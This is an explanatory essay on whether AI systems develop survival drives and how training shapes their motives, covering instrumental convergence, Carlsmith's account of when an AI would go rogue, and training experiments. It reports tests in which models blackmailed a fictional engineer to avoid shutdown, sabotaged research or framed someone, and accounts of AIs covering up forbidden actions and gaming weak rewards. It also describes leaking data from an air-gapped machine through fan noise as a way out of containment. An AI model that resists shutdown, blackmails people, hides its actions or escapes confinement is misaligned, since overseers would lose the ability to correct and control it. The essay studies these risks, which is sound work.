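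Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed AI has goals that are conditional and under outside control, so it need not develop a drive to survive. For example, a robot with the goal "deliver the parcel unless someone presses stop" gains nothing by ignoring the button. This is compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive, which covers only tendencies that nobody has counteracted. The remaining disagreement is whether developers can reliably give a capable system exactly that kind of goal.

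Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many simple environments, keeping options open is the best way to achieve most goals. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, staying on is best 75% of the time. But the proof relies on counting possible goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. It also shows only that staying on is useful, which is far from showing that an agent would seize power.

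In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considered agents with randomly selected desires, and found that rational choice is biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that preserve the agent's desires. This supports part of Bostrom's thesis, but the bias is much weaker than a drive that nearly every agent would share.

### Survival drives learned from human text

Evolution can also influence an AI indirectly. People who fear death wrote the text that language models learn from, and some of them wrote stories about machines that fight being turned off. A model that predicts such text well has learned how a character with a survival drive behaves.

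In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. In one example, the model reasoned, as Omohundro's chess robot would, that being decommissioned would end its ability to pursue its main goal, which was to serve American interests.

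Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless think imitation played a large part. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour it expected from an AI, an expectation it probably learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, although the name did not affect what sabotage could achieve. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not target blackmail. These results do not rule out instrumental reasoning, since a model can imitate a character's reasoning along with its actions.

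Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has told an anecdote about a chatbot as a sign that AIs "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) traced it to a test whose instructions told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and explained how it might copy itself to a new server. Hinton replied that any agent intelligent enough to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. He may be right, but the test is poor evidence for this because it gave the chatbot both an overriding goal and a way to survive.

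The argument from evolution therefore fails for language models that pursue long-term goals. It is much stronger for a network that only predicts protein structures, because that network has no human text to imitate and no plan that shutdown would interrupt.

### Whether gradient descent would produce kindness

Human aggression and human kindness both evolved, so an AI without the aggression may also lack the kindness. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradient descent will not reproduce human kindness.

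Early humans benefited from looking like good friends. The human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold a complete guide to seeming friendly or a list of every lie that is safe to tell. Genes that made people truly care about their friends and about honesty were a simpler way to get much the same result. Gradient descent can train networks that hold far more information. The 405 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times the size of the genome. Such a network could store a vast number of friendly responses without anything that amounts to caring.

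Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that training AIs in simulated tribes would solve the problem. Even evolution would probably not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish, and most other species lack them. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. Imitating kind people does not require kindness either, just as a model can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

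The comparison of sizes has a weakness, because gradient descent is more like learning during life than like natural selection. A brain with 100 trillion connections has plenty of room for case-by-case rules about lying, yet many people still tell the truth when a lie would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that genes push people towards honesty from birth, but then the important difference would be inborn rewards, not storage space. Their argument about imitation is stronger, since a model's friendly conversation doesn't establish whether it would stay friendly when it had something to gain from betrayal.

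### Whether safety requires human motives

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who replied to the book shortly before joining Anthropic, shares the concern that AI motives will be strange but is less convinced that this would lead to disaster. An AI that reshaped the world to fit its own values would need almost exactly the right ones, because even a small error could ruin the result. Carlsmith does not want anyone to build such a system yet. An AI that only follows instructions has the easier task of rejecting options such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. An aversion to those actions would be enough, whatever the AI's long-term aims, and that aversion need not resemble a human conscience.

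Carlsmith's account of whether an AI chooses to go rogue has four parts: how good its best permitted option is, how much it values the power it could gain, how bad a failed attempt would be, and how averse it is to the act itself. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the AI values success at 10 and failure at −6. The attempt is worth 5 − 3 = 2 on average, so it beats a permitted option worth 1. If the AI also has an aversion of 3 to the act, the attempt is worth −1 and the AI chooses the permitted option. The calculation is the same for any goal the AI might have, such as curing diseases or counting sand.

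Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier. Small changes to a picture that would not fool a person can make a classifier mislabel it, so the classifier evidently sorts images in a partly non-human way. It can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in its training data. Carlsmith also notes that language models learn concepts such as honesty early in training, so developers can aim at those concepts directly. Natural selection, by contrast, could not give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

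The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. A classifier that mislabels one picture in a thousand is still useful, but an AI that makes ten million important decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would cause about ten disasters. A capable AI may also search for a plan that its aversions do not cover, which has no equivalent when a classifier labels a picture. Carlsmith acknowledges that problem, accepts that strange motives are harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people.

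### Rules and alien concepts

An aversion to escaping works only if the AI's concept of escape covers the cases that matter. In 2015, Sotala raised the problem that an AI might start with human concepts and then acquire new ones that leave the old rules unclear.

Sotala drew on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who describes a concept as a region in a space of qualities. "Blue" is a region in a space of hue, saturation and brightness. Learners can add dimensions to such a space. Young children, for example, confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and learn to separate the two at about age five.

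Learning about a new dimension can leave an old boundary undefined. Suppose a rule forbids a robot to leave a square marked on the floor, and the robot represents only length and width. Once it learns about height, the rule could apply at every height or only up to three metres. All earlier examples of obeying or breaking the rule took place on the floor, so they fit both versions. Courts faced a similar question after the invention of aeroplanes, when they had to decide whether landowners could forbid flights over their land. They eventually limited ownership to a certain height.

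The rule "stay in the box" could fail in the same way. Security researchers have shown that software on a computer disconnected from every network can still leak data by changing the speed of the computer's fan, because a nearby microphone can pick up the change in sound. If developers assumed that disconnecting an AI's computer would keep all information in, an AI that discovered such a channel could obey the rule as they pictured it and still send information out.

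If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, an AI's concepts should often match ours in ordinary cases, but safety rules matter most in unusual ones. Even a perfect copy of human concepts would not always help, because people may have no settled view on cases they have never considered. An AI would then have to recognise that the rule was unclear and ask.

### Four ways to design an AI's motives

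Developers could try to make an AI's motives or concepts more human, or try to build a system without goals of its own.

| Design | Mechanism | Main benefit | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the brain's reward systems | Built-in social rewards guide learning | Might produce real care for others | Might also produce envy, spite and fear of death | Indirect, from people and animals |
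| Learn from human data and feedback | The system imitates text, then gets rewards for approved behaviour | Provides human concepts early in training | Teaches bad examples and can reward merely looking good | Strong for changes in behaviour, mixed for how widely they apply |
| Match human representations | Training penalises grouping things differently from people | Rules may keep their intended meaning in more cases | May lose useful distinctions and does not settle motives | Moderate, mostly from vision |
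| Build a system without goals of its own | The system estimates what is true and answers questions | Removes a reason to resist shutdown | Less useful than an agent, and people could turn it into one | Mostly theoretical |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, has worked on the first design in detail. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a largely innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part supplies rewards, such as pleasure in food or in a friend's approval. If researchers understood its social circuits, they could give an AI similar rewards and let it learn the rest.

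These circuits are hard to copy because they must respond to things that only the learning part can recognise, such as a friend's disappointment, and nobody knows exactly how they do it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that biologists are still guessing at why human values evolved, so a copy would probably miss something important. Even a faithful copy would be a problem, because it would include the survival drive that Zador and LeCun expected AI to lack. Developers would want to copy compassion without fear of death, and they don't yet know whether the two can be separated.

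Developers can match a network's representations to people's by adding a term to the training objective that penalises differences, such as grouping a dog with a car of the same colour when people group it with a wolf. Linsley and colleagues' training objective based on human markings worked similarly. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision networks to match human judgements of similarity, and the networks also handled unfamiliar images better. This approach might reduce the problem of alien concepts, but it would do little about motives.

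Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part of it would generate theories to explain its data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of different answers to a question. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, not as an example to imitate. It would have no task in the world that shutdown could interrupt, so instrumental convergence would give it little reason to avoid being shut down.

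Bengio suggested using such a system to check the actions of other AIs. If it estimated that an action had more than a set chance of causing serious harm, say 1%, the software would block the action. But someone could also ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. The combination would be an agent, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents.

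### How far training can shape character

Companies already use human data and feedback on a large scale, so this design has by far the most evidence. Kutasov and colleagues gave copies of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, different extra training, then measured how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. Because the copies had the same architecture, the differences in the table cannot come from it.

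| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

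The advice was the least similar to the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like those in the test, and the model trained on the advice also did best on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

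In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some stories described a character's inner thoughts while it set boundaries or coped with criticism. The researchers reasoned that what the model has learned about characters comes largely from human psychology, so a psychologically healthy character might generalise as a healthy person would. They are not sure the characters' psychological health mattered, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

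In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training at that later stage could still end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on first.

But the resulting character may not extend to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests it had not fully adopted the character.

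Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now looks for the causes of such behaviour in the models' internal activity, partly because the models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

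Other parts of training can work against the intended character. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour it describes to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can score well by appearing to succeed. It reports that character training does not overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. These findings fit Karpathy's view that rewarding language models for solving problems makes them less like the humans they first learned to imitate.

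Character training also depends on what a model has already learned. The stories and the advice worked on a network that had been trained on text about many people and could represent honesty, loyalty and blackmail. A network trained only on protein structures has no such concepts, so its developers would have to control its behaviour by other means, such as limiting what it can do.
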